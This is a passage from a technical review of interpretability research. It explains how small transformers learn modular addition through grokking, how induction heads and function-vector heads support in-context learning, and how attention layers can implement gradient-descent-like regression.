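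During the first 1,400 epochs the network memorized, and excluded loss fell along with training loss. From then until about epoch 9,400, training and test loss both stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was gradually switching from memorized answers to the general rule on the training data, with no visible change in accuracy. Test loss dropped only in the last phase, up to about epoch 14,000, when weight decay removed the remaining memorization, which had presumably been adding noise to the scores for unseen sums.

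The sudden rise in accuracy therefore came well after the network started learning the rule. But both measures depend on frequencies identified in the finished network, so they can't predict when a new network will grok, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge.

Nanda and colleagues also found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization. But Power and colleagues had seen grokking in a division run with weight decay switched off, which they did to make the delay more obvious. One possible reason for the difference is that Nanda and colleagues computed each update from the whole training set, while Power and colleagues normally used random batches and found that the resulting noise helps generalization. Noise can't be the whole explanation, since some of Power and colleagues' networks generalized without it when trained on most of the table.

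### Clock and Pizza

Networks that learn circular embeddings can use different algorithms to add. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight. Both learned circles in the embedding. The version with ordinary attention used the angle-adding algorithm, which they call the Clock. The version with constant attention used another algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

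The Clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Ordinary attention makes this possible, because one input can influence how much weight the other receives. Constant attention can only add the two points together or, equivalently, average them. The average lies inside the circle at

cos(w_k(a−b)/2) × (cos(w_k(a+b)/2), sin(w_k(a+b)/2))

Its direction depends on a + b, apart from a possible flip to the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and finding the answer means finding the right pair of opposite "pizza slices". An absolute value is enough to deal with the flip, and MLP neurons compute absolute values easily. The resulting score is

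|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The first factor is the Pizza's weakness because it is zero when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average does not distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. When p is odd, no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. In the example with p = 7, the factor is 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90 at the three frequencies, and the margin with all three is 1.52, compared with 3.50 for the Clock.

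Zhong and colleagues tested for this dependence on a − b. When they kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed at particular differences between the inputs. Accuracy rose to 91% with three circles, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The ordinary network reached 100% with three circles. On isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores. The Clock formula still explained 75%, so a formula can fit fairly well even when it describes the wrong algorithm.

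They then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two versions and found sharp transitions between the algorithms. Changing the network's width could also switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves. So even for this simple task, the training data alone did not determine which algorithm a network learned.

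### Other operations and other groups

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, found that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime use all frequencies about equally, while those trained on modular addition use a few. Embeddings taken from a network trained on addition hindered learning on multiplication.

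But networks may multiply with the same algorithm they use to add. Power and colleagues point out that every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 × 6 becomes 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 5. Leaving zero aside, multiplying means adding exponents, and a network that sees only arbitrary symbols can't distinguish the two tasks. A wave that is regular when the numbers are ordered by exponent spreads evenly over all frequencies when they are in their usual order, which is probably what Furuta and colleagues saw.

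The dispute over what networks learn is sharper for permutations. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group, meaning a set with a rule for combining any two elements, an element that changes nothing, and an inverse for each element. In this group, combining two elements in a different order can change the result.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks handle any finite group by using a representation, which assigns each element a matrix so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. On this account, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in the MLP layer, and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest when c is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and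 the trace is 2cos(w_k(a+b−c)), so the angle-adding algorithm is a special case.

In a network trained on the 120 permutations, traces from two representations explained 85% of the variation in the scores. Across training runs, networks differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general method but that its details are arbitrary.

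Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks trained under the same conditions but concluded instead that the networks use cosets. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Modulo 6, for example, {0, 3} is a subgroup, and {1, 4} and {2, 5} are its other cosets. Among permutations, those that send object 1 to place 3 form a coset. Suppose b sends object 1 to place 3, and a moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5. Doing b and then a must send object 1 to place 5, which cuts the possible answers from 120 to 24. Similar facts about the other objects determine the answer without matrix multiplication. Power and colleagues had already noticed in 2022 that the output weights of a network trained on this group clustered by coset.

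The evidence could seem to support both accounts because a network that checks cosets could produce exactly the scores that the matrix account predicts. If each candidate permutation is scored by the number of objects it sends to the right place, the correct one scores 5, and the nearest wrong ones, which swap two objects, score 3. The trace in one of the two representations that Chughtai and colleagues found is this count minus one. The other representation only records whether a permutation is even or odd, and the even and odd permutations are two cosets. Only the behaviour of the hidden neurons can therefore distinguish the two accounts. McCracken and colleagues, in the work discussed next, treat the coset result as refuting the claim that matrix composition is universal.

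### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are versions of one abstract algorithm, which they model on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder places the number in one coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets.

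A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate ones, which are sets of numbers close together on the circle for a given frequency. With p = 7, a neuron at frequency 1 centred on the answer 1 is active for 0, 1 and 2. At frequency 2, the corresponding neuron is active for 4, 1 and 5, so the only number in both sets is 1.

They also derived how many frequencies a network needs. If it adds cosines at randomly chosen frequencies, then for addition modulo 113, four are enough to give at least a 50% chance that the right answer scores higher than every other answer by at least a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times larger, six are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

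McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, and the networks usually kept full accuracy. Networks trained modulo 66 also more often learned frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, as the theory suggests. This is good evidence for a common structure in modular addition, but Clock and Pizza still fail on different inputs when circles are removed. Whether networks share "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed the description is. For groups between the cyclic ones and the full permutation groups, the claim of a common structure is still a conjecture.

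### Why the rule displaces the table

Once a table fits the training data, the training loss alone creates little pressure to replace it. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma and colleagues (2023) attribute the change to weight decay. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores for the right answers with small weights. The usual loss keeps falling as those scores grow, so the gradient pushes them up while weight decay penalizes the weights that produce them. Training therefore gradually favours the more efficient circuit, which is a simplicity bias if simplicity means small weights. The table comes first because the network learns it faster.

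Which circuit needs less squared weight depends on the amount of data, since only the table grows with each new sum. As an invented example, suppose the table needs 1 unit of squared weight per sum, while the rule needs 2,000 units in total to produce equally large scores. The table needs less for 1,000 sums and the rule needs less for 4,000, so the critical dataset size is 2,000. Doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the critical size doesn't change.

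Varma and colleagues confirmed in one-layer transformers that memorization becomes less efficient with more data, while the rule does not. They also predicted "ungrokking", and to test for it they took networks that had already generalized and trained them further on fewer examples. Below a critical number of examples, the networks went back to memorizing and lost their accuracy on unseen sums, and their final accuracy didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. The time it takes to find a rule can't easily explain this, since these networks had already found one. Near the critical number, some networks showed "semi-grokking", in which accuracy on unseen sums rises late but only partway.

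Other explanations of the delay don't involve circuits. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) studied how loss depends on the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low for all sufficiently large weights, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network whose initial weights are too large can therefore fit its training data right away and generalize only later, as weight decay brings the weights into that range. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking even in linear regression. A late rise in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model has discovered an algorithm like the Clock. Circuit efficiency is compatible with these results, and it explains which solution replaces the other in networks where researchers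 have identified both.

### How neurons settle on frequencies

Efficiency explains why training could favor a rule, but not why the rule consists of waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the training of networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. At the end of training, each neuron's input weights formed a single wave across the 23 numbers, and its output weights formed another wave at the same frequency.

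If the input wave was shifted by an angle φ, the output wave was shifted by 2φ. The algorithm requires this doubling because multiplying cos(wa + φ) by cos(wb + φ) produces a term in cos(w(a+b) + 2φ).

Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and He and colleagues showed mathematically that these frequencies compete within each neuron. A frequency grows faster when it starts out larger and when its input and output waves are closer to alignment. Growth also improves the alignment, so a frequency with a small early lead comes to dominate the neuron. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the initial weights largely determine which frequency dominates. Their proof assumes small starting weights and replaces the usual neuron, which sets negative values to zero, with one that squares its input. As a check, they swapped the function inside trained networks and found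 that squares and absolute values preserved perfect accuracy, while cubes reduced it to about 4%, roughly chance.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that this analysis assumes waves are the right units, because it starts by breaking the weights into waves. They tried to derive the waves from the data instead. For a fixed a, the answer is always b shifted by a places. Waves are the patterns in which every shift changes only the phase, so the main part of the gradient acts on each frequency separately early in training.

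In their equations, the growth of one part of a wave depends on the product of the other two parts, belonging to the second input and the output. If all three have the same size s, this simplifies to

ds/dt = Cs² − κs

where C depends on the data. A wave grows only if s is above κ/C, and otherwise weight decay shrinks it to nothing. With C = 1 and κ = 0.1, a wave of size 0.3 grows three times as fast as one of size 0.2, and a wave of size 0.05 dies out.

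Weight decay also determines which neurons survive. Wang and colleagues trained networks on 80% of the sums modulo 113, after replacing a tenth of the training labels with random ones. Without weight decay, the networks memorized all the training labels and got 0% on the test sums. With a decay of 0.0001, they were almost perfectly accurate on both the test sums and the random labels, which means they had learned the rule and also stored the random labels in a small lookup table. At 0.0005 they learned the rule but not the random labels, and at 0.001 they failed to learn.

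The approach also correctly predicted that, for XOR applied to the binary digits of numbers from 0 to 63, neurons would develop square-wave patterns called Hadamard functions. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their approximation holds throughout training, so it explains the choice of waves better than the later removal of the table.

The two studies of training also disagree about that removal. In the run by Nanda and colleagues, the total size of the weights was already falling while the rule formed. In the study by He and colleagues, it kept rising during the first part of generalization, and weight decay became dominant only later. The studies used different networks, data fractions and decay strengths, so either order may be possible.

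### Data fraction, width and training time

More training data mainly reduces the time a network takes to generalize. When Power and colleagues trained networks on 25–30% of the table for permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the table increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make generalization take five to eight times as long, although the time needed to fit the training examples hardly changed. With enough data, Nanda and colleagues saw training and test loss fall together, without grokking. Below the critical dataset size, extra training does not help, because memorizing the examples is more efficient than learning a general solution.

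Width affects the form of the rule a network learns more than whether it learns one. The wide networks of He and colleagues used all 11 frequencies available modulo 23, with the waves in each frequency group spread evenly over all phases. Individual neurons also produce some signal for wrong answers, but the even spread of phases cancels most of it. Two errors remain, at 2a and 2b, each half as strong as the correct signal. McCracken and colleagues found that widening a network weakened the traces of a second frequency in its neurons.

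Networks with more parameters can use fewer frequencies. In networks with one hidden layer and fixed inputs, McCracken and colleagues found about half as many frequencies as the modulus, or around 30 for moduli near 60. Adding another layer or a trainable embedding reduced this to a handful, and they don't know why.

Longer training most reliably replaces a table of memorized answers with a rule when something, such as weight decay, penalizes memorization. Longer training can also add parts to a rule. A network that Chughtai and colleagues trained on permutations learned to tell even permutations from odd ones by about epoch 250, but did not learn the other representation it needed until around epoch 50,000.

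## Copying patterns from the prompt

Names and phrases tend to recur within a document, even when they are rare in the training data. The best-understood algorithm in language models uses this repetition. An attention head called an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, looks at the token that followed it, and predicts that the same token will follow again.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, in which a model uses material in the prompt to get better at a task without any change to its weights. Later studies support the mechanism, but they support the broader claim less strongly, especially for larger models.

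### Two heads in two layers

Suppose a prompt contains token A followed by token B, and later A again. The algorithm predicts B in two steps. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" copies information from each token to the next position, so the vector at B records that the token before it was A. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A forms a query for positions whose previous token was A. The key at B matches this query, so the head attends to B and raises B's score as the next token.

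This takes two layers because a first-layer key at B can depend only on B and its position, since no earlier head has moved other information there. A single head that attended to the earlier A could copy only A, not the B after it. One layer can store particular pairs in its weights, such as "if 'Dursley' appeared earlier and the current token is 'Mrs', predict 'Dursley'". This works as a lookup table with an entry for every pair, whereas an induction head works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training.

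This is why Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads using random tokens. They repeated a random sequence and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token and raised that token's score. Heads that work in different ways can pass this test. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they saw evidence of a head that finds the earlier A and copies its position, say 5, to the current token. The induction head then adds one to that position and attends to position 6.

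Some heads that passed the test also matched text that was similar but not identical. When a model with 13 billion parameters read a sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the earlier word whose translation was due next. Another head worked on lines such as "purple snake: 2" and "June lion: 0", where the first word is a colour or a month, the second is an animal or a fruit, and the combination determines the number. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Olsson and colleagues picked these heads as examples, so we can't tell from them how much in-context learning works this way.

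### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training to find out when the heads form. Most had between one and six layers, and the six largest ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. This difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4, and it stayed there. The change came slightly earlier in the small models, at 1–3 billion tokens.

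Induction heads appeared over the same period, except in one-layer models, which developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning. The models' predictions also changed as expected. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

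Timing alone can't show that the heads caused the improvement. Perhaps the models were learning at that point to combine heads across layers in general, and induction was only one of several mechanisms that this made possible. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key already included some of the previous token's key:

k′(j) = s k(j) + (1 − s) k(j−1)

Here k(j) is the ordinary key at position j, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. An induction head no longer needs a separate previous-token head, so it should be able to form in one layer. One-layer models with this change did show the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than they did without the change.

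Ablations gave the strongest evidence. In small models without MLP layers, they showed that almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. The result is less conclusive for small models with MLP layers, because removing a head also disturbs whatever the MLP layers do with its output. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on the large models. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, compared with 200 of each small one, so a coincidence in timing is less surprising there. They therefore described the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as correlational.

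*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) replicated the timing in Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints. Several kinds of circuit component emerged at similar points in training whatever the model's size, and in most of the models induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. The timing therefore seems to depend more on the amount of training than on the number of parameters, although the type of data matters too. For instance, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts delay the heads.

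Size also made surprisingly little difference to the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. The largest models predicted better throughout, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, large and small models improved by similar amounts. Olsson and colleagues suspect that the same improvement is harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, so models with similar gaps may still differ in the mechanisms that produce them.

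### Counting symbols before counting pairs

It is hard to see from ordinary text what a model does before its induction heads form. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) instead used artificial sequences built from only two or three distinct symbols. For each sequence they drew a new random table giving the probability of each next symbol based on the current one, so a model could not store the table in its weights and had to estimate it from the prompt.

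Suppose the sequence so far is a b a b a a b a. There are three natural ways to predict the next symbol:

| Strategy | Probability of b |
|---|---|
| Treat both symbols as equally likely | 50% |
| Count single symbols | about 38% |
| Count what followed earlier a's | 67% |

The second row reflects that b makes up three of the eight symbols. The third uses the best estimate for these sequences,

(c + 1) / (N + k)

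where c is the number of times b has followed a, N is the number of times any symbol has followed a, and k is the number of different symbols. Here c = 3, N = 4 and k = 2.

A two-layer transformer without MLP layers went through these strategies in order. Its loss fell quickly to the level reached by counting single symbols, stayed near there for a long time, and then dropped suddenly to nearly the lowest possible value. By the end, its first layer attended to the previous symbol, and its second layer attended to symbols that had followed earlier copies of the current one. This is an induction head that combines all the earlier matches instead of copying one of them. The loss of a one-layer transformer never made the second drop. Counting single symbols already uses the prompt, so in this task the induction head improved in-context learning that had already begun.

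Edelman and colleagues tested whether the counting stage helps or hinders progress towards the final solution by training transformers on sequences in which single-symbol counts were uninformative. These transformers learned pair counting much faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. Simplicity bias therefore appears to have delayed learning of the better algorithm, although both solutions generalize to new sequences.

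Their analysis of a simplified model suggests why. The first layer gets little useful signal until the second layer has begun to match symbols with each other. Before then, the gradient mostly pushes the first layer to attend to the current symbol, which leads to single-symbol counting. The evidence for this order of events is clear in the simplified model but weaker in the transformers.

When each symbol depended on the previous two, transformers with three heads per layer passed through four stages and ended by counting triples. Transformers with one head per layer did no better than counting pairs. In this task, a small increase in network size made a more complex algorithm possible.

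### Copying that fades

Grokking replaces stored answers with a general rule. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues found that long training can also replace a general rule with stored answers. Their transformers saw eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and had to label a ninth image. The eight always included other images of the ninth image's character, so a model could copy their label. But each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize the labels instead.

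Singh and colleagues tested which strategy a model was using by randomly relabelling the characters in the prompt as 0 or 1, which made memorized labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. Chan and colleagues had used the same setting in 2022 but didn't see the decline because they stopped training after 500,000 steps, whereas most of Singh and colleagues' runs lasted 50 million.

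Making the networks deeper had no consistent effect on the decline. Wider networks reached higher accuracy and lost it more slowly. Singh and colleagues attribute this to reduced competition for space in the residual stream, since width helped networks that had to memorize but did not reliably help those that had to copy. Copying also lasted longer when the data contained more characters, so that each one appeared less often. More images per character led to a higher peak but a steeper decline.

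A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline for as long as Singh and colleagues trained their networks. This suggests that copying needs smaller weights than memorizing, as the rule for modular addition does when the training set is large enough. Without the penalty, something else must favour memorization. Attention may never match two images perfectly, so that copying leaves a little loss that stored labels can remove, but Singh and colleagues had not tested this.

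Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside a smaller, two-layer network without MLP layers as it performed a version of the task with two labelled images and a query. They found that the network's final strategy was to use its memory of which label went with each character to pick out the right label in the prompt and copy it. If the correct label was missing from the prompt, the network did little better than chance.

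To see which strategy dominated, they swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training, the network followed the swapped labels, as an induction head would. By the end, it gave the labels it had memorized. The second-layer heads barely changed over this period, but the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position, so the induction heads now helped look up memorized labels.

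Causal evidence supports this account. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, copying still rose and then declined, except for a short period at the start. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the behaviour stopped changing. They also found that copying could not emerge quickly on its own in this setting, because it depended on second-layer machinery that was developing at the same time for the strategy that later replaced it. Copying persisted if the prompt contained exactly the same image as the query, rather than another drawing of the same character.

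These results come from small networks trained on artificial tasks, and it is doubtful that large language models lose in-context learning in the same way. Natural text contains many rare words, and moderately skewed data of this kind delayed the decline in the 2023 experiments. The Pythia models' accuracy on tasks given by examples in the prompt rose gradually throughout training on 300 billion tokens.

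### Heads that encode the task

A model can't complete the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:" by literal copying, because the answer, "slow", doesn't appear in it. In 2023, two groups of researchers found that some attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, in this case "give the opposite", which they called a function vector or task vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without any useful examples.

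In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To rate a head, they averaged its output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in new prompts so that the examples were misleading, replaced the head's output with the average, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. For each type, they mainly studied the top 2% of heads.

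In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both the induction and function-vector groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the heads' induction and function-vector scores were correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head had a higher function-vector score than 90–95% of all heads. Removing the top induction heads could therefore also remove heads that encode the task.

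Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by leaving the top heads of the other type intact in each ablation. They tested the models on 19 language tasks, with ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy, but in models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced it about as little as removing random heads did. The difference between the two ablations grew with model size, and in the smallest model both types of head mattered about equally.

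Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues arises because the studies measured different things. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than ablating function-vector heads did, though less so as size increased. Below 160 million parameters, ablating either type had little more effect than removing random heads. This result is harder to reconcile with Olsson and colleagues' findings on small models, although those came from different networks and a different ablation procedure.

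The comparison may also somewhat favour function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their causal effect on example-based tasks but selected induction heads by their attention to repeated random tokens. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, which rules out the simplest form of circularity, but many of the test tasks resembled the selection tasks.

Induction heads remain important in models of similar size when the task itself is to predict recurring sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on artificial token sequences. Removing all induction heads reduced the accuracy of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model lost most of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Because the control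 heads were chosen at random, some of the damage could come from losing anything else the induction heads do.

So which heads matter depends on both the task and the size of the model. It isn't clear what changes as models grow. Yin and Steinhardt found similar induction scores across sizes and no clear trend in function-vector scores. The highest function-vector scores were in two mid-sized Pythia models whose heads are unusually wide for models of that size, which suggests that a network's shape may matter as well as its parameter count.

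Induction heads may also help function-vector heads form. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared about 1,000 steps into training, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared at around 16,000 steps, or 34 billion tokens, and continued to strengthen. Many of them had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads, though they had only eight checkpoints per model.

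Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, unlike the symbol counts that delayed learning in the experiments of Edelman and colleagues. But this doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads that seem to change may combine induction with another mechanism, so that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. In that case, function-vector heads without much induction behaviour should matter less, yet removing them still did substantial damage. A more direct test, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work, would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

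## Fitting a line from examples in the prompt

An induction head reuses an answer that is already in the prompt. Some in-context tasks require a number that isn't in the prompt, so the network has to calculate it. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues studied one such task, for which statisticians already know the best possible predictions.

Each prompt lists pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and ends with a new x whose y the network must predict. The same hidden rule generates every pair in a prompt:

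y = w·x

If x is a single number, w is the slope of a line through the origin. Garg and colleagues made each x a list of 20 numbers, so w was a list of 20 slopes. To compute w·x, multiply each slope by the matching entry of x and add the results. They drew a new w for every training prompt, so the network had to work out the slopes from the pairs.

### What the outputs rule out

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters on 32 million of these prompts. Twenty noise-free pairs are enough to determine 20 slopes, so least squares, which chooses the slopes with the smallest total squared error on the examples, makes no errors once it has 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.

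The network can't have done this by recalling a similar rule from training. Even the closest of the 32 million rules it had seen would give an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained on only 10,000 distinct rules, the closest would give an error of about 0.5, but the network did nearly as well. It wasn't averaging the examples most similar to the new x either. In one test, the new x usually lay in a different region from all the examples, and the error after 40 examples rose only to 0.004.

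The transformer also made some of the mistakes that least squares makes. When Garg and colleagues added noise to the y values at test time, its error peaked at around 20 examples. Least squares has the same peak, because it fits the noise when there are about as many examples as slopes. But the match holds only near the training conditions. Tripling every x, which makes no difference to least squares, raised the transformer's error after 40 examples to 0.58.

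All of this evidence comes from outputs, and several procedures lead to the least-squares answer.

### A gradient step inside an attention layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that a transformer trains a small linear model while it reads the prompt. The slopes of this inner model exist only in the activations. If the inner model starts at w = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent on the examples, its slopes and its prediction for the new x are

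w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

prediction = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

where η is the learning rate and the sums run over the examples. An attention head can compute the second line directly. Its keys are the example inputs xᵢ, its query is the new x, and the information it copies from each example is ηyᵢ. This works exactly only for linear attention, which uses the match between query and key as it stands. Ordinary attention passes the matches through a softmax, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to one.

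To see whether training finds this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with ten examples and ten slopes. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights also agreed with weights that the researchers had worked out by hand, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. Applying the trained layer repeatedly, with a damping factor, lowered the loss just as repeated gradient steps did.

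This is strong internal evidence, and there is also a proof. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows that one layer of linear attention reaches its lowest possible loss on this kind of data by taking one step of gradient descent. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, also learn this algorithm, so it isn't specific to transformers.

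The implications for ordinary transformers are less clear. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that such analyses depend on linear attention, regression tasks and tokens that each already contain an x and its y. Von Oswald and colleagues had tested the last assumption by giving a two-layer network x and y as separate tokens. Shortly before the loss fell, the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests that it was joining each x to its y, much as a previous-token head supplies the information an induction head needs. The network then matched one step of gradient descent, not two. They could train it only with softmax in the first layer. In their other experiments, softmax attention matched gradient descent less closely than linear attention did.

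### Deeper networks and faster methods

A network with K layers could take K gradient steps, but gradient descent is slow when the examples determine some slopes more precisely than others. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.25 in another. With a learning rate of 1, the first step removes all the error in the sharper direction but leaves 75% in the shallower one, where 24% remains after five steps.

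The deeper networks of von Oswald and colleagues did better than this. Their two-layer and five-layer transformers had a lower loss than two and five steps of gradient descent, and behaved like a variant that they called GD++. Before each step, GD++ transforms the inputs:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

Here X contains the example inputs, I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged, and γ is a tuned constant. The transformation shrinks inputs most in the directions of greatest curvature. With γ = 0.5, curvatures of 1 and 0.25 become 0.25 and 0.19, so one learning rate works well for both directions.

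For a two-layer network that used the same weights in both layers, von Oswald and colleagues could again average the trained weights with hand-built ones without hurting performance. Averaging failed for the five-layer network with separate weights in each layer. That network's outputs matched GD++ almost perfectly, but only after they tuned ten constants, two per layer. So the internal evidence gets weaker as the networks get closer to realistic ones. A parallel proposal by Akyürek and colleagues needs several layers in sequence for a single gradient step, and von Oswald and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether training finds those weights.

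Fu and colleagues proposed a different candidate, iterative Newton steps. The least-squares slopes are S⁻¹Xy, where S = XXᵀ and y lists the example outputs. Newton's iteration starts with a rough guess A for the inverse of S and improves it by

A ← 2A − ASA

Each step of Newton's method squares the remaining error. In the shallow direction above, starting from the same 75%, the error falls to 56%, 32%, 10%, 1% and 0.01%. If each layer performs one step, gradient descent lowers the error by a constant factor per layer, while Newton's method brings it close to zero over a few layers. Both GD++ and Newton's method correct for curvature, so showing that a model beats plain gradient descent doesn't distinguish between them.

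### Known rules or any rule

When every prompt uses a new rule, memorizing rules doesn't help a network. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead drew the rule for each training prompt from a fixed set of M rules, which they call tasks, and added noise with variance σ² to each y. Two predictors are then natural candidates for what the network learns.

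The memorizing predictor, dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), stores the M tasks and averages them according to how well each fits the prompt:

w_dMMSE = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

The outer sum runs over the stored tasks wᵢ and the inner sum over the examples in the prompt. This is more than a lookup table, because the network has to use the prompt to choose among the stored tasks, but its estimate of the slope can never fall outside their range.

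The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a pull towards zero. If the slopes come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best estimate is

w_ridge = (XXᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹Xy

Suppose the training slopes are −1 and +1, the noise variance is 1, and a new prompt has a true slope of 0.5. All ten examples happen to be x = 1, y = 0.5. Ridge estimates the slope as 5/(10 + 1), or about 0.45. For dMMSE, the total squared error is 2.5 with slope +1 and 22.5 with slope −1. Half the difference is 10, so +1 gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of −1, and the estimate is about 1.00. More examples of the same kind would bring the ridge estimate closer to the true slope of 0.5 but move the dMMSE estimate even closer to 1.

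On a training task, dMMSE is the better choice. If the true slope is 1 and all ten examples are x = 1, y = 1, dMMSE again estimates about 1.00 and ridge only 0.91. Training loss is therefore always lower with dMMSE, and a network that uses ridge is somewhat less accurate on its training tasks than it could be.

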